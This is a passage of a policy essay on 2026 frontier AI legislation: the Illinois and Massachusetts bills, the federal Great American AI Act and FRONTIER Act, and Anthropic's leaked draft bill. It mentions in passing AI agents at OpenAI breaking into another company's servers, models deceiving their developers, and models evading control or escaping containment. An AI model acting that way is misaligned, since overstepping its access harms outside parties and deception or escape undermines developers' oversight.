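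Build American AI was the most open about this. Its director, Nathan Leamer, was content for Congress to block state rules without adding protections. In November 2025 its parent super PAC began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, and Leamer spoke of "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach" (Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025)). Evidence of that demand is harder to find. In a Gallup survey cited in the House Democrats' letter, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

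## The Illinois and Massachusetts bills, 2026

When Illinois senators began filing frontier AI bills in February 2026, California and New York had already passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress had failed to block those laws, and most people in the Illinois debate took them as a starting point. They disagreed about who should check that a company was following its framework and who should pay if its model caused a disaster. By July, Massachusetts senators were also considering how often outsiders should test the models themselves.

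### OpenAI's liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February. Cutinello (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, that the bill was "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

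Strangely, this threshold could have blocked negligence suits over larger attacks but not smaller ones. Suppose a developer's protocol includes a weak test for help with nerve agents. The developer runs the test and releases the model, and an attacker uses it. The victims could still sue the developer for negligence if the attack injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol only had to summarize the developer's tests and precautions at a high level, with no minimum standard or outside check. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. Complying with another state's similar law also counted, so a company already following SB 53 would probably have gained the shield without doing anything new.

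Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, asked two law professors about SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when companies do highly dangerous things, their state of mind usually doesn't matter, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for so little. The bill would have let companies choose their own precautions. That makes its liability shield harder to defend than one that depends on precautions chosen by a regulator, because a company that takes those has done what the public asked of it.

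Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The shield covered only the largest disasters and excluded reckless conduct, so "all" was an exaggeration. The objection is still consistent with Anthropic's 2024 proposal to California, which relied on liability to make developers write good protocols. SB 3444 would have let developers write their own protocols but removed most of that incentive to write good ones.

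OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still giving people and businesses access to the technology. Its broader argument had only partly changed since 2024, when it told California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead because of its resources, expertise and institutions. But she now saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in creating "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

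SB 3444 shows what OpenAI wanted from the states. A developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models, the same two routes OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept in August 2025. The act would also have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules. So OpenAI still thought federal experts should do the testing, but it had stopped arguing that states should pass no law in the meantime.

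By mid-May, OpenAI had distanced itself from the bill's liability shield. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote in testimony published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had supported the bill for its coordinated approach to safety and had been "silent" on liability, which some people took as an endorsement.

That explanation is hard to accept. The shield is the bill's first operative sentence, and publishing the protocol and report is a condition for getting it, so a developer that published neither would not have broken any rule. Without the shield, SB 3444 would have required almost nothing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". The bill never got out of committee, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, according to the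 Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### What an Illinois auditor checks

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. According to Transformer, it grew out of her SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported in April and which also covered chatbots and children. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers only catastrophic risk. Most of it follows SB 53, including the definitions and the whistleblower protections, while the 72-hour reporting deadline and the penalties match New York's. It gives victims no new right to sue but, unlike SB 3444, doesn't limit their existing rights.

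The Illinois law's main addition is an audit requirement. Legislators in California and New York had each removed an audit clause in 2025, so Illinois became the first state with one, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework.

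Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help users with pathogens, and to have a named executive approve the results before release. If the company releases a model before the executive has approved it, the auditor can read the unredacted test records and report the violation. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the test was any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky.

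The company chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. To qualify, an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

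The company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted copy, which seems a mistake in a law meant to check companies' claims instead of trusting them. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

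### Who supported SB 315, and when

Ninia Linero of the trade association TechNet objected to the audits, telling a committee on 20 May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The complaint is reasonable for a new profession, and the law's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" doesn't help much when nobody has agreed on standards for AI safety. But checking whether a company kept a specific promise takes fairly ordinary judgement. The work becomes subjective mainly when the promise is vague, and the company can avoid that by writing a clearer framework.

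TechNet's Jarrett Catlin had also warned in April, at a hearing on several AI bills, that Illinois might become a "compliance outlier" and that companies might stop operating there. This repeated the innovation-flight argument, which applies poorly to SB 315 because two of the companies that would have to comply had endorsed the bill. Legislators estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so companies that left all three to avoid an audit would lose a lot of business.

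The American Innovators Network also opposed SB 315. The bill passed the House unanimously in late May, and only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it. Build American AI then announced its support, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. In January, the group had signed the coalition letter asking Congress to override state AI laws. It gave up nothing by endorsing the bill after a unanimous vote, and the endorsement couldn't help the bill pass, so this is weak evidence that the group had changed its mind. It does suggest that the group no longer saw much to gain from opposing a bill with so much support.

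Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July. Its first deadline is in January 2027, when large developers must start filing yearly statements that identify their major owners and paying a share of the state's costs of administering the law.

### Testing the models every four months

Massachusetts senators went further. On 24 July, they passed a $575.4 million economic development package that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). An amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added three layers of checking for large frontier developers.

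The first is a public risk report, which the developer would have to update at least every 180 days. It would cover the models the developer has released and any in-house models that are materially more capable. The report would have to state how much risk remains after the developer's precautions and give enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". SB 53 requires developers to summarize their risk assessments, but not to make a case that an outsider could follow.

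The second layer is a yearly compliance audit, mostly in the same words as the Illinois one. The third, which is new in American state law, would require an independent evaluator to assess the danger from the models themselves at least every 120 days.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and the disclosure rules? | How much catastrophic risk do its models pose? |
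| Frequency | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Necessary documents, including unredacted ones | The same, plus the company's most capable models and answers to questions |
| Who publishes the report | The company | The evaluator |
| Who pays | The company | The company, unless the state arranges other funding |
| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence | Standards to be set by the attorney general, who must also explore licensing |

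If the executive in the earlier example had approved the company's pathogen test on schedule, the Illinois auditor would find nothing wrong. The Massachusetts evaluator could still try the model, decide that the test had missed something, and publish a report disagreeing with the company's estimate of the risk. Evaluators would also have to assess how well the models can automate AI research and whether that makes the other risks harder to control.

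The proposal would put pressure on companies through publicity, and perhaps through the risk that a court might later hold it against them if they ignored an evaluator's warning. It would not let the evaluator block a release.

The schedule is flawed because it could require an extra evaluation each year. A company would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report, and its evaluations could be no more than 120 days apart. If an evaluation also has to begin within those 30 days, a company that reports every 180 days would have at least 150 days between the evaluations that follow its reports. It would have to add evaluations in between, for a total of about four a year instead of three. It could avoid the extra one by publishing its risk reports every 120 days as well.

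A bigger problem is that the first evaluators might start work before their qualifications are settled. Evaluations could start in January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to produce a plan for evaluators' qualifications and funding. Evaluators would at least have to certify their independence to the attorney general and list their funding sources, which Illinois doesn't require.

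### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal. Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety" and still leaves room for innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Encode and the Secure AI Project also supported it, and Wisor's group wrote to the legislators negotiating the final text. Wisor had already given the main reason in Illinois, when he called outside evaluation of the risks themselves the next step after audits.

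OpenAI and Google opposed the proposal. In letters to legislators in August, OpenAI suggested that Massachusetts consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result". PYMNTS reports Google's opposition but not its reasons.

The debate had moved far since 2024, when OpenAI thought California should have no frontier law. Now the company was recommending another state's law, including its audit requirement, as the model for Massachusetts. But it was using the patchwork argument much as Hochul had in New York, to keep a later bill from going beyond an earlier one. OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 even though the bill went beyond the laws in California and New York, so the company can't object to every difference between states.

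The two states' requirements don't conflict. The audit clauses are so similar that one auditor could probably do most of the work for both states, though the evaluations would be an extra duty. Fragmentation would become a real burden if several states each required their own evaluator on a different schedule. The better objections to a single state's requirement are that frequent testing is expensive, there may be too few good evaluators, and giving outsiders access to unreleased models creates a security risk. The proposal addresses the security risk by allowing companies to set reasonable security rules, and it would have the attorney general help new evaluation groups get started.

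Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, agreed that regulation should be a federal priority but argued that states should step in while supporting innovation. Moberg (2026) reported the interview for Axios in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. It took place at an event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules, according to Beale (2026) in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*. Those gifts don't show that anyone changed a vote, but people who worry about OpenAI's influence over SB 3444 should be equally suspicious of Anthropic's influence in Massachusetts.

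The proposal may pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with evaluators. The House had passed its own version of the package, which contained no frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, so negotiators from both chambers have to agree on one text. They had not done so by 6 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill dies. The package also contains a disputed change to a tax rebate law, and either chamber could trade the AI rules away for something it cares about more.

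### Do stronger state laws raise the price of a federal deal?

Safety groups also pushed for audits in Illinois because they expected Congress to offer a federal standard in exchange for blocking state laws, and they wanted that standard to be as strong as possible. "They have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books," Wisor told Transformer in May. Representative Jay Obernolte was then offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer predicted the offer would no longer succeed, because safety groups would now insist on audits too.

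Federal offers improved as state laws got stronger. Neither the 2025 moratorium nor the White House's March 2026 framework included federal safety duties. By May, Obernolte was offering transparency requirements. In early June, about a week after the Illinois vote, he and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that included licensed auditors.

However, the Illinois vote could not have produced that draft within a week, although the drafters could have been following SB 315 for months. Anthropic's Mythos model had also alarmed both parties since April, and even Senator Ted Cruz had acknowledged a need "to protect against catastrophic risk". That alarm could have strengthened the state and federal proposals independently.

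The theory is also incomplete, because safety groups can demand more only if they can block a deal that doesn't meet their demands. They relied on a broad coalition to defeat the moratorium, and many members of that coalition might accept a law that protects children but doesn't require audits. SB 315 lets companies follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law only if that standard requires equivalent audits. This makes Illinois's preference clear, but Congress could still override the whole law.

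Transformer called SB 315 "not a particularly burdensome bill" and took the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that compliance would be easy. If so, those two companies have little reason to make major concessions in Washington to escape it. Safety groups have the most bargaining power when companies badly want to be rid of a state law, but the companies then also have more reason to lobby for preemption with nothing in return. OpenAI and Google have already said they don't want the Massachusetts evaluations, so those would better test whether state laws give safety groups bargaining power than SB 315 does.

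## The federal frontier AI bills, 2026

In November 2025, White House staff drafted an order that dismissed catastrophic AI risk as speculation. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and in June President Trump signed an order that involved the National Security Agency in testing frontier models for part of the risk the earlier draft had dismissed. Members of Congress then wrote their most detailed frontier AI bill yet. Anthropic, which had wanted a federal law for at least a year, spent the autumn defending its own draft bill against groups that were usually its allies.

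### Washington after Mythos

The June order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate frontier models' cyberattack capabilities before release. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), LawAI's Charlie Bullock recounts that senior officials had begun to speak of balancing innovation and safety. They even considered requiring developers to get approval before each release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

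On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export-control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone. *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reported that several members of Congress said they were shocked and had not been formally briefed. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

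No state frontier law lets officials do anything like this, and the administration had spent months trying to get rid of those laws. Bullock was unsure whether the directive was wise, but thought the process was a serious problem in itself. Officials seemed to have been caught by surprise, they relied on legal powers not designed for AI, and Anthropic got no due process. People with different views of the danger could agree that this was a bad way to regulate.

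The White House had changed its view of the danger more than its view of what to do about it. In early June it was still sceptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It also still wanted to preempt state AI laws. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) criticised a deal that the White House was reportedly considering, in which technology firms would get some preemption in return for backing a set of bills on online safety rather than frontier safety.

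Other Republicans changed their positions less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run most of the programmes Congress was discussing, remained publicly sceptical of AI safety concerns while some of his Cabinet colleagues came to accept them. In September, after new warnings from people in the industry, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI development, warned about China and said safety was the companies' responsibility. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that David Sacks, who designed the administration's hands-off approach, answered Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace by telling Anthropic to go ahead and slow down without waiting for permission. Trump also rejected a slowdown, citing Chinese competition.

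Johnson's argument differs greatly from the one in the 2025 draft order. If the companies have a duty to make their models safe, then the models must be capable of doing harm, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone should check. A weakness in Sacks's reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, a point Amodei's side had been making since SB 1047.

### The Great American AI Act

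Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. As a compromise, Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted audits, and Trahan accepted preemption, which had already drawn her considerable criticism. She wrote that Mythos had moved her to act. Two more members from each party joined them, Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

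The 269-page draft covers a lot besides frontier models, including a rule that employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Its frontier provisions come largely from the states, and some of its disclosure wording is almost identical to SB 53's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two in detail.

| | State laws | Federal draft |
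|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Any that trains a model above 10^26 operations | Same, but only with over $50 million in yearly revenue |
| Catastrophic harm | Must come from a single incident | No such limit |
| Reportable incidents | Mostly ones that have already hurt someone | No harm needed, but deception by a model is not listed |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
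| Audits | Illinois only, yearly, with no licensing of auditors | Every six months, by licensed auditors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

Some of these differences make the draft weaker than SB 53. The laboratory in the earlier example, which has $20 million in revenue and trains a frontier model, has a few basic duties under SB 53 but would have had none under the draft. The draft also leaves out deception, which is odd because a model deceiving its developer is one of the few warning signs that can appear before anyone is hurt.

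Other parts of the draft are stricter. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had used the copy, which New York's amended law doesn't require. A series of smaller incidents might also together count as a catastrophe, which they can't under SB 53.

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may be less stringent than the states', since a state might be able to punish several violations in one day. I expect the draft's counting of penalties by day to matter more. A company that failed to publish its safety framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, while under California law a court might treat the same failure as one violation, with a penalty of at most $1 million.

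The auditors are the draft's most important addition. Unlike the Illinois auditors, they would have to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. The government could order extra audits after a serious incident.

The draft would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, and have it license these auditors, with the power to revoke their licences. It would also move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator, and authorise $100 million a year for it. Bullock argues that audits need licensing to work, because without it auditors will compete to be the least demanding. He doesn't blame the Illinois legislature for leaving licensing out, because he doubts that any state could run such a programme.

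The Commerce Department could also set a minimum standard for the documents that companies publish. Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence, but his company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock describes as cursory. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one.

The draft had two gaps that Trahan's office said it might fix. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, not if they revealed a serious but legal danger. The government could also punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor, but it was unclear whether it could punish one for ignoring the auditor's findings.

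Bullock shares OpenAI's 2024 premise that the federal government is best equipped for this work, and concludes that Congress should start building that capacity now because it takes years. A department led by Lutnick might not build it well. Bullock answers that the legal powers would still be there if a later crisis made officials want to use them. That seems right, but it is a modest benefit compared with the loss of state laws already in force.

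### What "specifically regulating" might cover

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would not cover generally applicable laws or laws about activities after deployment. Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing its training objectives, training or fine-tuning it, and testing whether it is fit to release.

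Some commentators read this as replacing only the three state frontier laws with a stronger federal version. Bullock thinks that trade would be very reasonable and that most safety groups would accept it or at least stop objecting. But he doubts that a court would read the phrase so narrowly.

No existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", so judges would have to compare the phrase with similar ones. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI development would be broader, since it would cover any law connected to the subject. The federal law on spam email displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, and courts applying it look at the text of the state law. Bullock expects judges to place the draft's phrase between these two and to consider what a state law does in practice.

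His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law already barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California said it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Andreessen Horowitz cited a different case, about pig housing, against SB 1047. California won that case, but the Court decided it on the Constitution alone, whereas in the slaughterhouse case a federal statute displaced state rules.

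The test produces strange results when applied to AI. Suppose a state requires that chatbots never encourage children to harm themselves. If a company can comply by adding a filter to its finished product, the law governs deployment and probably survives. If filters don't work well enough and the company has to retrain the model, the law starts to look like a command to developers. The state's power to require this protection would then depend on how well filters work at the time.

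| State law | Likely result under Bullock's reading |
|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Preempted |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted |
| Texas's AI law, which among other things bans developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material | At least partly preempted |
| Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic discrimination | Preempted |
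| Idaho's chatbot safety law and similar ones | Uncertain |
| General laws, such as those against fraud | Not preempted |

The Future of Privacy Forum was a little less certain about laws outside the frontier group, but saw the same difficulty, because many state laws put duties on developers and deployers together. The ambiguous phrase mattered politically as well as legally, because it gave the broad coalition that had defeated the 2025 moratorium a reason to oppose this bill too.

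Bullock worried even more about state laws that hadn't been passed yet. The states passed SB 53 and its successors as first steps, and as models improve, legislators may be willing to pass bills in 2027 or 2028 that would have had no chance in 2026. Congress has a much harder time passing bills than the states do, so a federal law that was adequate in 2026 could stay in place long after it no longer was. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but said that as written it was worse than nothing. When Democrats on a House AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", he asked which bill did.

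### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It still relied on independent evaluators, who must be licensed and meet federal standards, and it still preempted state law. But its preemption clause targeted state laws on "frontier AI", such as those of California, New York and Illinois, and expressly exempted child safety and some other subjects, according to Hashim's Transformer article *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

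This is close to the like-for-like trade that Bullock had said he could accept. It would no longer be unclear whether a state's chatbot law counted as a law about training. But the change doesn't address his other worry. The preemption clause would still apply to a state that wanted to go beyond the federal rules on frontier models, as Massachusetts senators tried to do later that month with evaluations every 120 days.

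The bill made little progress in 2026. In October, Stanciuc (2026) still described it as the main AI safety bill before Congress in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but that was because it had little competition. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The companies' proposals and the Senate talks

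OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation in June. OpenAI's plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", proposed a national framework with an outside evaluator who could not block a release. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework also relied on independent testing. On 10 June, two days before the export directive, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar, 2026).

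Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards.

The two companies agreed on federal rules and outside testing but differed on whether a bad test result should be able to stop a model.

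Three senators were working on a separate bill: Majority Leader John Thune; Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September, people who spoke to Semafor called it the only bill with a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). But Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

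That report rests on unnamed sources, and it doesn't show that Anthropic opposed regulation, since a company can also hold out for a stricter bill. But it suggests that the company had a lot of influence, because three senators, one of whom controlled the Senate's schedule, apparently thought it worth waiting for a single developer that would have to obey the law.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

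Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft took the same numbers as California's SB 53 but used them to determine when the government could act at all. In SB 53 they determine which risks a company has to write about, so a broad reading means some extra paperwork for the company.

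If an evaluator found that a new model gives expert help in making a pathogen, it would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce could not order the company to stop. It would have to make a detailed case in federal court, separate from the evaluator's, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. If no known group was planning an attack, the company could argue that the risk was foreseeable but not imminent. If the model instead gave help with a nerve agent, Commerce might have no case, because the list that Politico quoted includes biological weapons but not chemical ones.

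The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

Requiring a court order is not unreasonable in itself. California's attorney general would have needed one to stop a release under SB 1047, and the export directive was a recent example of what officials can do without one. But SB 1047's standard was unreasonable risk, which is much easier to prove than the imminent risk required by Anthropic's draft. The draft also barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, and barred state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded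 that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

Anthropic had already asked for a similar imminence test in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. The October draft, which some readers saw as a betrayal, partly repeated that position, although the models and the politics had both changed in the two years since.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence. Labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock repeated his warning that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Illinois's law doesn't license auditors either, and safety groups had supported it. But it left other states free to pass stronger laws, while Anthropic's draft would have preempted state rules on disclosure, third-party evaluation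 and incident reporting, though not on child safety or civil rights.

Hashim also objected that the draft couldn't adapt. It would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI thought that anyone who preempts state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time". This seems to me the best of the criticisms because it follows from Anthropic's own beliefs. The company compares Congress to the slow-moving Treebeard, so it shouldn't want a law that only Congress can update.

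The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in a few respects. Hashim credited it with good rules on companies' security and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. But he thought it was mainly the work of a company that wanted protection after the executive branch had mistreated it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, was harsher, saying that Anthropic feared the government's power over Anthropic more than the government's lack of power over everyone. Hashim also cited Alex Bores as a critic, though groups with ties to Anthropic had supported Bores's run for Congress.

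### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as the June framework put into legal language, which a few offices had wanted to see. It left out some of what Anthropic hoped would become law, partly because some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready.

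Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody puts their ideal law into a draft like this. He objected that a draft shows what its author would settle for, and that legislators would bargain down from it. That is a fair point about any company's proposal, and especially about Anthropic's, because legislators who want a weak law could say the safety-minded developer had asked for it.

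Amodei gave a different account on 7 December. He said some congressional offices had asked for language, but his team went too far by turning it into something that looked like a complete bill, with preemption terms that were too broad. He had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that the bill contained sensible policies for Congress to act on. He may well not have read it, but legislators could hardly have known that.

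Some people online had the opposite worry, that Anthropic's regulatory strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. Sacks had likewise warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers most. Anthropic therefore faced two accusations of regulatory capture, that it wanted heavy rules to burden its rivals and that it wanted light rules to protect itself. The October draft fits the second accusation much better.

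### A different proposal in November

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline of what he now wanted in a law. It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. It is not a revised bill, but it differs greatly from the October text on the disputed points.

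| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Stopping a model | Court order, for an imminent risk of a listed kind | Agency decision under a defined procedure |
| What can be stopped | Release or use | Release, or a training run inside the company |
| State laws | Several kinds preempted | Free to go further in most areas |

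Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a company from training a model it judged too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent risk. Amodei would base the limits on what a model can do rather than how much computing a company uses, because this rewards companies for making models safer. The embedded evaluators would work like bank examiners, with the access of an employee. A company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of that rule for itself. Amodei also wrote that compliance shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, a protection the Illinois bill backed by OpenAI had offered.

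Two years after Anthropic tried to narrow SB 1047's enforcement, its chief executive asked for an agency that could use its own judgement to stop AI training, a power SB 1047 never included. No other organisation in these fights has moved as far towards supporting stricter law.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay the same day that called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But the essay did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Amodei's proposal is now closer than OpenAI's to the licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023.

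It is reasonable to wait before giving Anthropic much credit, because it published a strong framework in June and then circulated a weak bill. In his December post, Amodei said the company would support the five principles, along with federal law that mainly sets a floor for the states, and that this would soon be clear. He also promised to back existing state and federal bills that fit the principles or try to amend them, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), which reprints the post in Chinese. Support for a bill that works to Anthropic's own disadvantage would be much better evidence than another essay.

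Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. IAPP reported in September that House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that anything they pass has to survive a presidential veto. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sees the situation as a chance for a light-touch law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

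A federal floor, which would leave states free to set stricter rules, would be harder to pass. Obernolte agreed to licensed auditors in exchange for preemption, and most of the companies and Republicans who want a national law want it because it would replace the state laws, so a floor offers them little. Its supporters would need either something else to trade or the two-thirds majority in both chambers required to override a veto.

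## Whether the risks stayed speculative and whether companies left

In August 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Mission Local contacted them after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026. Most declined to comment or didn't reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna's reason, that regulation works better at the federal level, does not address whether the risks were real. Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress, said that "we were right, and the critics were wrong".

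He was right about some of the critics. People who called the risks speculative were making at least four different claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

### Four versions of the speculative-risk argument

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No precedent | AI has never caused a harm of this kind | A catastrophe, or a smaller event of the same kind |
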